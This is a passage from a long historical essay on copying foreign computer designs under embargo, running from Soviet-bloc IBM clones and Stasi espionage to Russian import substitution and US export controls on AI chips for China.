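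By then the fastest Fujitsu and Hitachi processors were about as fast as IBM's, and sometimes faster, while Soviet mainframes were seven or eight years behind. Fujitsu had overtaken IBM's Japanese subsidiary in sales within Japan in 1979. Fujitsu exported through its partners Amdahl, Siemens and ICL, and Hitachi through National Semiconductor in the United States. But IBM's worldwide computer revenue was still roughly ten times Fujitsu's.

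Both firms still depended on IBM's next design, even with better factories. The sooner a compatible manufacturer learned what IBM had changed, the sooner it could sell a rival machine. Hitachi obtained some confidential IBM workbooks on a new mainframe, the 3081, and sought the rest. A consultant it approached told IBM, and the FBI set up a fake company to sell Hitachi the information. In June 1982, after Hitachi had paid more than half a million dollars, American authorities charged employees of Hitachi and of Mitsubishi Electric. Hitachi pleaded guilty the next year. The criminal fine was only $10,000, but Hitachi also had to settle with IBM and pay for using its software.

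Fujitsu and IBM had a dispute over operating systems that Fujitsu had modelled on IBM's. They settled in 1983, then disagreed about what the settlement meant and went to arbitration. In 1988 the arbitrators set Fujitsu's total payments at about $833 million. They also let Fujitsu's programmers study certain IBM software under supervision in a secure building and take away only the information needed for compatibility. The Soviet bloc had copied IBM's software without paying, but it never obtained a reliable way to learn about the next version.

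### Poland: a licence for part of a computer

Poland had far less to build on. According to Sikora, who worked from Polish government archives, it had 76 computers in operation in 1965, about as many as Ireland. Government specialists reported in 1966 that Poland's semiconductor industry was five years behind the leading countries and that the gap was growing every year. Its factories had made about seven million semiconductor devices in 1965, roughly half the planned number.

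In 1966 a Polish state commission decided to build a computer that could run Western programs, because Poland had few programs of its own. In the summer of 1967 Poland agreed to buy two 1904 computers from the British company ICT, which soon became part of ICL. In return, ICT provided the machine's software and logical documentation, including the processor's structure and a description of each instruction. It also trained Polish specialists in Britain and answered their questions.

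ICT did not hand over its construction drawings or manufacturing methods. These were company secrets, and Sikora thinks the embargo probably covered them too. So the engineers at Elwro, the computer factory in Wrocław, had to design their own circuits. Their computer was a functional duplicate, like those of the Unified System, but they had the original manufacturer's help.

Elwro produced the first Odra 1304s in 1969, two years after the agreement. The Soviet commission recommended IBM's architecture in January 1967, but the Unified System's operating systems reached customers only in 1973. The licence doesn't account for all of that difference, because the Odra 1304 was a single model built from transistors, while the Unified System was a family of computers that needed integrated circuits and the cooperation of six countries.

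But the licence probably does explain much of the difference in software. Polish programmers had ICT's own software, could compare their computer with a real 1904, and could ask ICT why something failed. The programmers at the Moscow institute had no such help from IBM. Sikora concludes that Poland gained more know-how in this period from official negotiations with Western companies than from intelligence work.

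The licence could not make up for poor components. Polish factories had tried and failed to master the newer methods of making transistors. A few years later France sold Poland a transistor technology, which broke CoCom's rules and angered the Americans and British. The licence also gave Poland no control over ICL's plans. In the mid-1970s ICL introduced the 2900 series, which had a different architecture, to succeed the 1900. Elwro went on making computers compatible with the 1900, and Polish railways still had an Odra in use in 2010.

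The Soviet Union was meanwhile organising the Unified System. In February 1968 Soviet officials told a Polish delegation that IBM had refused to license its integrated-circuit machines to any socialist country. The Soviet officials were interested in how Elwro had made the Odra compatible with ICT's software, and visited the factory in March. In July they said they had based the design on IBM's interface, and argued that this was legal because IBM had not registered its patent in the bloc. But they continued to discuss ICL's System-4, which Poland preferred.

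Moscow could offer Poland a large market but much less technology. In August it proposed to buy 150 million roubles' worth of Polish computer equipment between 1971 and 1975, or up to 300 million in a more ambitious version. A Soviet chip plant could sell Poland at most 10,000 chips a year, while the Poles calculated that they would need a new factory making about seven million. The Soviet side said that it could not supply production-line documents for at least two years, and that the line would also need about $5 million of Western equipment.

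ICL's final offer covered complete documentation for its medium and large machines. In return, it wanted the bloc to buy about 200 computers over five years, for some $200 million, and hinted that it might accept 100.

Poland signed the agreement on the Unified System on 23 December 1969. Kalmykov had ruled out the Soviet ICL option five days earlier, but Polish officials left Moscow believing that ICL would be chosen. They reported that Kalmykov supported ICL and Rakovsky supported IBM, the opposite of what Rameev had written down. Sikora thinks the Soviet Union may have pretended to be undecided to keep Poland in the talks, but also that the final decision may not have come until 1970. In January 1970 a senior Polish official, Jerzy Metera, complained that the delay had stopped work on Poland's processor for the Unified System, and urged his government to sign with ICL without waiting.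 The government did not sign, and the processor followed IBM's design.

### East Germany: what the spies brought back

By the end of 1988, the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, employed about 260 full-time staff in a section for stealing science and technology. For each item that informants sent from the West, the section entered the date, the source and some keywords in a database. The database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck.

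Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the database to estimate what the spying was worth. Its science and technology records contain 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989. The two economists assigned the 2,000 most common keywords to industries and so matched 151,627 items to at least one of 16 industries. About two thirds concerned computers, office machines and electronics.

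Glitz and Meyersson then compared total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital, in each East German industry and its West German counterpart. They tested whether the gap narrowed more over three years in industries that had just received more stolen information relative to their output (Glitz and Meyersson 2017, an earlier draft). They allowed for the initial gap, each country's patent applications, and lasting differences between industries.

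They estimate that without the spying, East German productivity as a share of West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower by the end of the Cold War. If the real share was 40 per cent, for example, it would have been just under 35 per cent. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as productivity about 15 per cent higher than without espionage, and puts the gain at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

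The Stasi may have sent its spies to industries that were about to change anyway. Glitz and Meyersson tried to rule this out by using only information from informants who were already active in 1970, before the Stasi could know which industries would matter later. In another test, they used the loss of productive informants, often because they had retired or changed jobs. Both tests suggested an effect at least as large as the main estimate. In the draft, they also checked 18 other countries, mostly Western, which had received none of the stolen material, and found no similar effect.

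The direction of the result is more certain than its size. In the 2017 draft, the estimated loss without espionage was about 6 per cent, less than half the published figure. With 16 industries, a few unusual ones can also change the result. In the online appendix, Glitz and Meyersson report a test on output per worker. If espionage had no effect, a result at least as strong would still occur about one time in eight, or about one time in three in the version that uses only the older informants.

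The gains came mostly from a few high-quality items and were largest in industries already close to West Germany's level. Engineers who nearly understood a process could use the missing details, while those further behind often could not. Electronics received the most information but remained far behind. The draft estimated that West German electronics was about five times as productive as East German electronics in 1989, and would have been more than six times as productive without the spying. The published appendix uses revised productivity figures and puts the average gap for the period at about eight times.

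The study also found that industries receiving more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In a *Science* article reposted by OODA Loop, Meyersson said that espionage seems to "eat up" investment in research. But the two economists had no consistent figures for research spending, so they used patents instead. An engineer who adapts a stolen process may do a lot of research and still have nothing new to patent. The evidence is therefore better for a fall in original invention than for a fall in research as a whole.

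### The one-megabit chip

East Germany's leaders wanted to make their own one-megabit memory chip. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, who ran the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena, asked the Stasi for documents and samples. The Stasi already had an office inside the company. According to the historian Kristie Macrakis, quoted in the 2017 draft, informants had delivered manufacturing information, a sample and the chip's technology by September 1988.

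That same month Zeiss presented its own first samples to Erich Honecker, the East German leader. Japanese firms had been mass-producing one-megabit chips for about two years. East Germany made some in a pilot plant but collapsed before mass production began.

No reliable figure exists for the cost of this chip alone. Investment in all East German microelectronics in the second half of the 1980s is usually estimated at about 14 billion marks. In October 1989 the head of state planning, Gerhard Schürer, told the party leadership that the country's microelectronic products cost several times as much as those on the world market. The state was subsidising their use and export with more than three billion marks a year.

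The Stasi's foreign intelligence service had an annual operating budget of 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks in the late 1980s. Stolen information was therefore cheap compared with the factories needed to use it. Macrakis thinks espionage reached its limits when East Germany turned to advanced computing, because copying memory chips was far more demanding than earlier copying.

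She has called East German industrial espionage ultimately a failure, but Georgia Tech, her university, quotes her welcoming the study as a statistical version of her own work. *Out of Sight* (2008), an article by a Boston University historian, is more sceptical about the Stasi's reputation for operational success. Whether the spying succeeded depends partly on what one expected from it. It probably made East German industry more productive than it would otherwise have been, but it did not produce a chip industry that could cover its costs.

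### Why the results differed

| | Japan | Poland's Odra | East Germany | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market pressure | Strong, from rivals at home and IBM abroad | Weak; planned economy | Weak; planned economy | Weak; planned economy |
| Supplier access | RCA licence, Amdahl partnership and Western equipment | ICT's logic documents, software and training | Mostly published and stolen information | Published and stolen information; some legal purchases |
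| Manufacturing skill | High, with mass production of chips | Low in components | Good workmanship, but poor at mass-producing chips | Low, especially in chips and disks |
| Freedom to improve | Free to redesign hardware, but tied to IBM's software | Free to design circuits, but tied to ICT's software | Free to redesign the ES-1040, but tied to IBM's software | Free to redesign hardware, but tied to IBM's software |
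| Result | Processors level with IBM's | A compatible computer in two years | Higher productivity, but no competitive chip | Mainframes 7–8 years behind |

All four countries could design their own circuits but had to keep the features that existing programs relied on, so freedom to improve on the original explains little of the difference between them. They differed more in what they could do with a better design. Fujitsu could put one into production and sell it to customers who would otherwise have bought from IBM. A Soviet team still had to get its chips from another ministry, and its customers could not go elsewhere.

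The Japanese case disproves the claim that copying always leaves a country well behind. But copying can fail even in a market economy. RCA also followed IBM's architecture, with American suppliers and customers, and lost so much money that it left the computer business in 1971.

Japan had nearly all of these advantages at once, so it is harder to tell which mattered most. It was also an American ally and a CoCom member, so its factories could buy equipment that the Soviet Union had to smuggle. A market economy under the same embargo would be a better comparison, but none of these countries was one.

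Poland gives the clearest evidence for the value of a cooperative supplier, since its economy and components were no better than the Soviet Union's, but the evidence comes from one fairly simple machine. East Germany's experience shows that more information about a product is not enough to manufacture it competitively. Glitz and Meyersson's comparison of 16 industries is more systematic than a comparison of four countries, but it measures average productivity, which doesn't show whether a different policy would have given East Germany a working chip industry.

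## 1968–2026: what happened to Soviet and Russian design skills

Around 1968, the Soviet Union had 26 institutes and design bureaus developing computers or their parts, and more than 30 plants making them, according to Przhijalkovskiy's history for the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. The choice of IBM's architecture changed what many people at these organizations worked on. Some teams fared much better than others, though opponents of the choice later described it as the end of a golden age.

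### Where the designers went

Rameev's team in Penza lost the most. In 1968 and 1969 some of his deputies were designing the Ural-25, a multiprocessor computer, and Rameev had started on the Ural-21, which would have used integrated circuits. Malinovsky is probably wrong to write that the Ural-21 was already in production. Nitussov, in *Bashir Iskanderovich Rameev*, mentions only theoretical research on it, and Przhijalkovskiy's production figures list neither machine. The Penza plant went on building older Urals until 1975.

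Rameev's own career as a designer had ended. In 1971, after resigning from the Unified System, he took what Nitussov calls a "rather bureaucratic" job at the State Committee on Science and Technology. He spent the next 20 years coordinating other people's projects, assessing their quality and looking after the state library of algorithms and programs.

Some of the engineers he had trained went to work in Minsk, including Przhijalkovskiy, who argued against him at the 1969 meeting, and V. Ya. Pykhtin, who became a chief designer of the IBM-compatible personal computers developed there in the 1980s. Some of the skill that had gone into the Urals therefore went into the Unified System too.

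In Moscow, SKB-245 became the base for NITsEVT, the lead institute for the Unified System. Sulim also planned to put Lebedev's institute, an old rival of SKB-245, into NITsEVT, but that part of the plan failed. The Unified System's organisers still asked Lebedev to take part, and Malinovsky says he refused because his institute was going to make "something extraordinary".

The institute had already lost some of its freedom before the choice of IBM. Nikita Khrushchev, who fell from power in 1964, had ordered its transfer from the Academy of Sciences to industry, where, Malinovsky complains, scientists worked only under orders.

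Lebedev gave up the directorship in 1973 because of ill health and died the next year. Malinovsky believes the decision to copy IBM hastened Lebedev's death, but also describes him as a chain smoker with a serious lung disease.

His successor, V. S. Burtsev, led the Elbrus project. According to Prokhorov's *System software history in the USSR and in the world* (2026), the designers aimed for about 100 million operations a second, roughly a hundred times the speed of the BESM-6. They also wrote their own operating systems and compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions.

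Other groups at the institute pursued different designs. Kuzminsky counts the AS-6, the Elbrus-1K2 and the Elbrus-B as direct descendants of the BESM-6, and the Elbrus-B could run BESM-6 programs. A. A. Sokolov, who had worked on the M-20, designed a fast processor known as the Elbrus-3-1. Boris Babayan led work on the Elbrus-3, which had a different architecture.

Mikhail Kartsev, who had helped Brook build the M-1, had his own institute for military computers. Rogachev and Mukhtarulin trace four generations of his real-time machines, from the M-4 to the M-13, in *Четыре поколения вычислительных машин М.А. Карцева*. The later machines were for missile defence and had original architectures. The institute was marking its 55th anniversary in 2022, according to *Вспоминаем Валерия Сергеевича Мухтарулина*, a tribute published that year to one of its engineers.

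### Was there a golden age to destroy?

Malinovsky calls copying the System/360 the first step in giving up a leading position that Soviet scientists had won in the 1950s and 1960s, and copying American microprocessors the second. Cappiello (2010) writes in *Minding the Gap* that the change of policy "hamstrung" an entire branch of Soviet science almost immediately, and quotes Sulim's later judgement that "we chose the wrong one" of two possible paths.

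Cappiello took Sulim's remark from Malinovsky's book, so the two accounts are not independent. Cappiello also treats the 1967 decree as a decision to abandon Soviet computer research, although the decree ordered a large expansion of Soviet computing.

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called the copying of the System/360 a great American victory in the Cold War. Kuzminsky, who reports the remark, thinks the damage was narrower. He believes that slowing or stopping the BESM line hurt scientific computing, and possibly aerospace, but that the Unified System greatly benefited other users, such as offices calculating wages. He would have continued both lines, though he leaves aside whether the country could have afforded both.

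Prokhorov argues that the years of copying redirected the Soviet school of system programming rather than destroying it. The mass-produced machines gave programmers work on compatibility and networks, while science and defence continued to get original computers. The survival of the Elbrus and Kartsev teams supports him, but their machines reached few people. Kuzminsky says factories built very few of the first two Elbrus models.

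Even the celebrated BESM-6 was rare. Przhijalkovskiy counts 454, compared with 16,919 Unified System computers from Soviet and Bulgarian factories. Rameev's last family was rarer still, at 325 computers. The country mostly lost the chance to find out whether a Soviet architecture could serve ordinary users, rather than an industry that was already serving them well.

Rameev returned to the question in a 1991 study, which Malinovsky summarises. At the start of 1989 the country had 13,613 general-purpose computers. A quarter of them, 3,396, were ES-1022s, which Rameev matched with an IBM model of 1965. The country still had almost nine tenths of all the ES-1022s that Soviet and Bulgarian factories had made. Rameev estimated that breakdowns and idle time cost about 500 million roubles in 1989.

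He had opposed the IBM decision, and his figures do not show that Soviet designs would have done better. Przhijalkovskiy says that late deliveries of the Soviet-designed Elbrus supercomputers were one reason for a plan in the late 1980s to add a supercomputer to the Unified System. Major customers wanted it, including the Institute of Applied Mathematics, once one of the main users of Soviet scientific machines.

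### What the programmers learned

Soviet and IBM programmers came from different traditions. In 1952 Moscow State University set up a programming specialisation within computational mathematics. Its teachers treated a program as a mathematical object that could be proved correct. Prokhorov contrasts this with the West, where programming developed as an engineering craft.

NITsEVT hired many young graduates of this university and of a Moscow engineering physics institute to adapt IBM's programs and documentation. Levin considered them the decisive factor in adopting the System/360's software. The CIA reported a "tremendous morale problem" among them in 1980, because the work was tedious and seemed uncreative. The agency also thought that so much routine coding went against a Soviet preference for mathematics and theory.

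The tension the CIA described is believable, although its analysts were watching from outside and gave no figures on morale. M. R. Shura-Bura, who had taken over the university's specialisation and taught programmers to analyse programs formally, led the analysis of IBM's smaller operating system. The CIA suspected that this analysis was a rushed effort to deal with software problems that remained after many Unified System computers had reached customers.

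Adapting a large program can teach developers a lot about how it works, but it gives them less practice in deciding what a program should do, dividing the work among hundreds of people and dealing with the consequences. Soviet specialists' grasp of IBM's design remained weak. The CIA also said that the country had few competent systems programmers, that it needed them for priority projects, and that it had not managed to develop large software systems successfully, at least for civilian use. Soviet developers seemed to have learned little that they used elsewhere, even from the big Western systems at Intourist and Aeroflot.

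The government did begin to value the work. In 1979 it gave software specialists a USSR State Prize for the first time.

Far more people also learned to use computers. Textbooks on the Unified System had much larger printings than earlier ones, and the skills they taught were useful at thousands of installations, whereas knowledge of the M-20's instructions was useful in few places. Soviet programmers also wrote original software for the new machines. Kuzminsky thinks the most widespread of these programs was PRIMUS, which handled users at terminals.

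The Unified System therefore probably helped the average user and application programmer more than it helped the few people who might have designed the next operating system, and the Soviet Union was short of both groups.

### From Soviet factories to second-hand IBMs

The Unified System's designers kept developing new models until the 1990s, but they increasingly lacked chips. By 1984 IBM, Amdahl, Fujitsu and Hitachi were building their large computers with gate arrays, which are chips that a factory makes with standard blocks of transistors, leaving the last layers of wiring for later. Computer designers then decide how to connect the blocks, which is faster than designing a whole chip.

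In 1983 NITsEVT arranged to do this with partly finished chips from Micron, a Soviet chipmaker. It set up a department to design the chips' final two layers. According to Przhijalkovskiy, the minister split the department from the institute in May 1985 because he feared a reorganisation. The computer designers and chip designers then quarrelled over science, management and money. Their first computer with the new chips, the ES-1087, appeared only in 1988. A state commission recommended it for production, but the Penza plant refused to make it, saying it lacked the money and equipment.

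The money was running out elsewhere too. Przhijalkovskiy says the government gave only a million roubles for developing hardware and software in a year when IBM spent about $4.5 billion. (The English text gives the year as 1998, apparently a misprint for 1988.) In 1989 funding stopped for one of the main models of the fourth series.

The break-up of the Soviet Union disrupted computer production. The ES-1130, finished in 1989, was five times as fast as an earlier model and half its size. Its chips came from Vilnius, and the supply became unreliable after Lithuania became independent. Factories made 237 ES-1130s before production ended in 1995. By then NITsEVT had lost many of its staff and most of its market, and it completed a single ES-1181 that year.

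The same problem affected personal computers. In 1986 the government told three ministries to produce about a million IBM-compatible machines as soon as possible. Minsk designed 12 types and built 115,780 computers by 1997. Soviet chipmakers supplied only an 8-bit equivalent of an Intel processor, so Przhijalkovskiy's colleagues could not offer 16- and 32-bit machines until they could buy processors abroad after 1990. New private companies then found it more profitable to import computers, or assemble them from imported parts, than to develop Russian ones.

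About 5,000 Unified System computers were still working in 1999. Roughly 1,500 users had replaced theirs with second-hand IBM 4381s, and about 100 had bought newer IBM mainframes. Kuzminsky's institute had a used 4381 that never failed. Two companies that came out of NITsEVT, RESTART and ES-Leasing, moved customers' old software to IBM computers. Because the machines were compatible, users could finally change suppliers easily, but this came too late to help the Soviet manufacturers.

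Babayan's group became part of MCST, a company originally called the Moscow Center of SPARC Technologies. SPARC was a processor architecture from Sun Microsystems, an American company that gave the group work in the 1990s. In 2004 Intel hired Babayan and many of his engineers. MCST continued without them and developed processors under the Elbrus name.

Other programmers found work that needed no Russian hardware. Prokhorov thinks Russian companies do best in fields that reward mathematical training, such as cryptography and security. Companies such as Yandex, in internet search, and Kaspersky Lab, in antivirus software, competed with Western rivals but depended on foreign equipment. The Russia Program's 2026 policy paper *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* says that about 90 per cent of Russian spending on computing infrastructure in 2014 went to foreign suppliers.

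### Elbrus and Baikal

MCST's Elbrus processors use very long instruction word (VLIW) design, an approach Babayan had pursued in the Elbrus-3. Suppose a payroll program has to add a bonus to one worker's wage and calculate another worker's tax. Neither calculation depends on the other, so a processor can do both at once. Most modern processors find such independent operations while the program is running. In a VLIW design, the compiler finds them beforehand and packs them into one long instruction.

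VLIW allows simpler control circuits, but the compiler has to find enough independent operations to keep the processor busy. Kuzminsky says writing such compilers remains very difficult. Intel tried the approach in its Itanium processors and eventually ended the line. An Itanium cluster at the Russian Academy's computing centre ran far below its theoretical peak. VLIW is still useful in specialised devices that process signals or images, but an original design does not by itself make Elbrus a good general-purpose processor.

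Baikal Electronics, another Russian company, made a choice closer to that of the Unified System's designers by building processors on the British ARM architecture, which already had a great deal of software. But both companies relied on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer of chips designed by other companies, to produce their processors.

A chip has to be designed for a particular factory's process. A manufacturer such as TSMC gives its customers detailed specifications, including how close together two wires may run and how quickly each standard circuit switches. Designers use these to arrange millions of circuits and check that every signal arrives on time. Another factory's circuits have different sizes and speeds, so to move a design there, engineers have to redo the layout, repeat the checks and pay for new masks. The Unified System's engineers had faced a simpler form of this problem when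 IBM's microcode did not suit Soviet circuits.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, TSMC suspended shipments to Russia. In June, Taiwan banned exports to Russia of processors that ran faster than 25 megahertz or had arithmetic units wider than 32 bits, among other limits. Personal computers had passed 25 megahertz by the early 1990s, so the ban covered every modern PC processor.

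The Russia Program reports that more than 300,000 finished or partly finished Baikal processors remained in Taiwan and that Baikal Electronics froze production of its server processor, the Baikal-S. In December 2022 Maksut Shadaev, Russia's minister of digital development, said that the intellectual property and documentation were Russian but that no factory in the country could make the chips.

The government looked into moving production to two Chinese manufacturers, SMIC and Hua Hong. According to the Russia Program, both manufacturers were unwilling because they feared American sanctions. The two Russian companies would also have had to redesign their processors for the new factories.

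### Import substitution and China

Russia began trying to replace foreign technology long before 2022. After the annexation of Crimea and the first Western sanctions in 2014, the government set up a register of Russian software, which came into effect in 2016. State bodies generally had to buy from the register if it listed a suitable product. In March 2022 a decree banned new purchases of foreign software for critical infrastructure, a category that includes systems run by private companies in fields such as banking, energy and health care.

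Alexei Badaev makes the Russian case for this policy in *Евросоюз на пути к цифровому суверенитету* (2026). He argues that a country under sanctions and cyberattack has to keep its public services, banks and defence industry working, and that its own software industry needs protection to survive. In his view, this justifies strict rules, tax breaks and priority funding. He adds that European regulators are now adopting measures Russia has used for years. Badaev runs Cyberprotect, a software company that benefits from such a policy, but the danger he describes is real. Microsoft, Oracle and SAP suspended sales and support in Russia in 2022.

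The critics' best evidence is what the policy produced. Until recently, registration depended mainly on who owned a program and how much the company paid for foreign licences. A company could register software made largely from foreign open-source code. In 2021 the government limited a tax exemption to registered software, and the Russia Program says companies responded more by changing their legal structures than by writing new programs. The digital ministry itself used Microsoft Teams until that year. Since 2026 registered programs have had to work with Russian operating systems, but only a small share of them do.

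The government tried to fix some of these faults with a law of July 2025, which created separate registers to distinguish programs with real Russian development from those that merely met the formal rules. Even a Russian program that is worse or more expensive than a foreign one is useful in an embargo, as long as it works and its makers can maintain it.

Import substitution has achieved much less in hardware. By 2026 Russia still lacked the factories to make modern processors, according to the Russia Program. Sanctions cover servers, network switches and the graphics processors that AI developers use. Russian companies can still buy some of this equipment through intermediaries, but prices are higher and deliveries less certain. Russia's data centres had about 2.6 gigawatts of grid connections in April 2024, around 1 per cent of the country's generating capacity. The price of rack space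 in Moscow rose 35 per cent that year.

The clearest signs of growing reliance on China are in software and AI models that Russian companies adapt. In a 2024 study by the Russian company K2 Cyber Security, 30 per cent of companies said that import substitution had in practice meant moving from Western to Chinese software. The Russia Program gives no comparable figures for chips or servers. It also argues that the United States should keep some influence over Russian technology, and this argument depends partly on China taking America's place.

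The Chinese chip factories' refusal suggests that Russian companies cannot count on China to manufacture their designs, though they may be able to buy finished Chinese equipment. American sanctions can therefore still limit what Russia gets from China, even though China is not taking part in them.

### Designs without factories, and factories without designs

By 2022 Russian engineers had designed processors more advanced than any the Soviet Union had made, but Russia could not manufacture them. Soviet factories in the 1970s made slow, unreliable computers from chips that followed American designs, though a Taiwanese export ban could not have stopped them. A state that expects an embargo may benefit more from a mediocre domestic factory than from an excellent design that only a foreign company can manufacture.

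Design skill is useful even without a factory, because it helps a country judge what it is buying and can earn money when a manufacturer abroad will take the order. But engineers can move to another employer, as Babayan's did when Intel hired them, which preserves their skill but may do little for the country that trained them. A factory is harder to move and can give its owner considerable power. TSMC sells no processors of its own, but when it stopped shipments in 2022, both Elbrus and Baikal were left without a manufacturer.

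Owning a factory is not enough either, as the Soviet Union found with the memory plant it bought for Yerevan. Making a foreign design on local equipment also takes design skill. Soviet engineers could alter their copy of the Texas Instruments chip because they knew what their own factories could make. A designer who has only worked with TSMC's process would have to learn what a Russian factory can make before it could produce their chips.

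## 2018–2026: China's AI chips under export controls

China is in a stronger position than Russia because its factories can make AI chips for Chinese designers. But they depend on foreign machines and cannot make enough chips. Most AI developers use graphics processors designed by the American company Nvidia and manufactured by TSMC in Taiwan. The United States has restricted China's access to Nvidia's best chips and to the machines China would need to make equivalents.

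### American controls and their reversals

The controls rest on a 2018 law that gives the president broad power to restrict technology exports and has no expiry date. As Lind and Mastanduno recount, the first Trump administration used its powers mainly against two Chinese telecommunications companies, ZTE and Huawei. In October 2022 the Biden administration began to restrict what the whole Chinese chip industry could buy. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the Commerce Department has expanded the controls since then "in fits and starts".

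| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| From 2018 | Restrictions on ZTE and Huawei | Tighter |
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New performance limits for chips, and licences for 43 more countries to stop resale | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and 24 more types of chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
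| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and some model weights | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Controls on Nvidia's H20 chip and on chip-design software | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Government says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| By August 2025 | Sales of the H20 and design software allowed again | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 chip | Looser |
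| November 2026 | Controls on renting chips abroad | Tighter |

Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to comply with earlier US export limits. The US government reportedly let sales resume in exchange for China relaxing controls on critical minerals. Lind and Mastanduno think this kind of bargaining undermines controls meant to hold back a rival's military.

After a summit with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in 2025, President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a more powerful chip. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington approved ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the US government could collect a 25 per cent tariff.

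Beijing then held up the deliveries. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found in July that more buyers had American licences but hardly any chips had arrived. In August Beijing let in the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

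On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the previous quarter. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

### The rules in December 2026

Anyone who wants to send advanced AI chips to China still needs an American licence. Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips in other countries and use them over the internet until 19 November 2026, when a rule restricting this took effect. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing controls through data centres in third countries.

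The rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the values it works on. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several linked sites.

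Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where American officials fear that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies with American headquarters are mostly exempt. The rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

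Chip factories must presume that an advanced chip ordered by a designer without American approval is a restricted data-centre chip, and the November rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise. This makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their designs made abroad.

In September 2025 the US government extended its controls on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, since a blacklisted company could otherwise buy through a subsidiary. It suspended the change two months later, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

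### Huawei's own design

Huawei's Ascend chips are the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Most of an AI model's computing time goes to multiplying large tables of numbers. Ascend chips do this with Huawei's own instructions and its low-level software, CANN, so they cannot run programs compiled for Nvidia chips.

This matters less than it would have to a Soviet computer centre in 1970. Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a free set of tools for describing a calculation without specifying which chip will run it. Huawei supplies software that connects PyTorch to its Ascend chips, so a developer can often move a model without rewriting it. But to make a model run fast, engineers write special low-level routines for the operations it uses most, and they have to rewrite these for Ascend.

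The Ascend chips therefore resemble the Ural and Elbrus computers more than the Unified System. Rameev and Lebedev's successors also designed their own architectures, but they had few customers and little software. Huawei has large customers who are short of chips, and it can use open software that developers around the world maintain.

Huawei's chips cannot individually match the best ones, so it connects more of them. When several chips train a model, each calculates a part and must exchange results with the others before the next step begins. If the messages travel slowly, the chips spend much of their time waiting. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) says Huawei's connections cut the time a message takes to cross one link from 2 microseconds to 0.2 and carry 15 times as much data as ordinary networks. Up to 8,192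 Ascend 950 chips can work as one machine, which Huawei calls a supernode.

Soviet engineers similarly divided a microprocessor among several small chips. Huawei's method of connecting weaker chips requires more of them. Lind and Mastanduno cite an expert's estimate that a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more H800s, an export version of Nvidia's H100, to do the work of 1,000 H100s. Running more chips also takes more electricity, which China has in abundance, but Huawei is already short of chips.

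Memory is another weak point. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it running. Chinese companies could still buy large amounts of it abroad before the December 2024 controls. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) lists in-house memory among the ways Huawei is trying to narrow the gap with Nvidia.

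### Chips for CUDA programs

Other Chinese companies have tried to make their chips run programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Developers have written a vast amount of code for CUDA since 2007. Moore Threads, which a former head of Nvidia's China business founded in 2020, supplies a tool that converts CUDA programs for its own processors. MetaX has designed its software to accept CUDA programs.

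A CUDA program divides a calculation among thousands of small tasks, each of which might multiply one weight by one input. The converter replaces Nvidia's commands with the new chip's equivalents, and a compiler turns the result into instructions that chip understands, so the chip can be completely different from Nvidia's. The Unified System's designers had less freedom. They wanted to run programs already translated into IBM's instructions, so their machines had to reproduce those instructions exactly.

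Even so, this is the closest Chinese equivalent of the Unified System, and it has some of the same problems. Programmers tune fast CUDA programs to the number of tasks Nvidia's chips handle together and the size of their fastest memory, so a converted program may give the right answer on another chip but run too slowly to be useful. Nvidia also supplies some of its most important libraries only in compiled form, so a rival has to write its own versions. Nvidia's licence forbids developers to take its compiled output apart to run it on other companies' chips.

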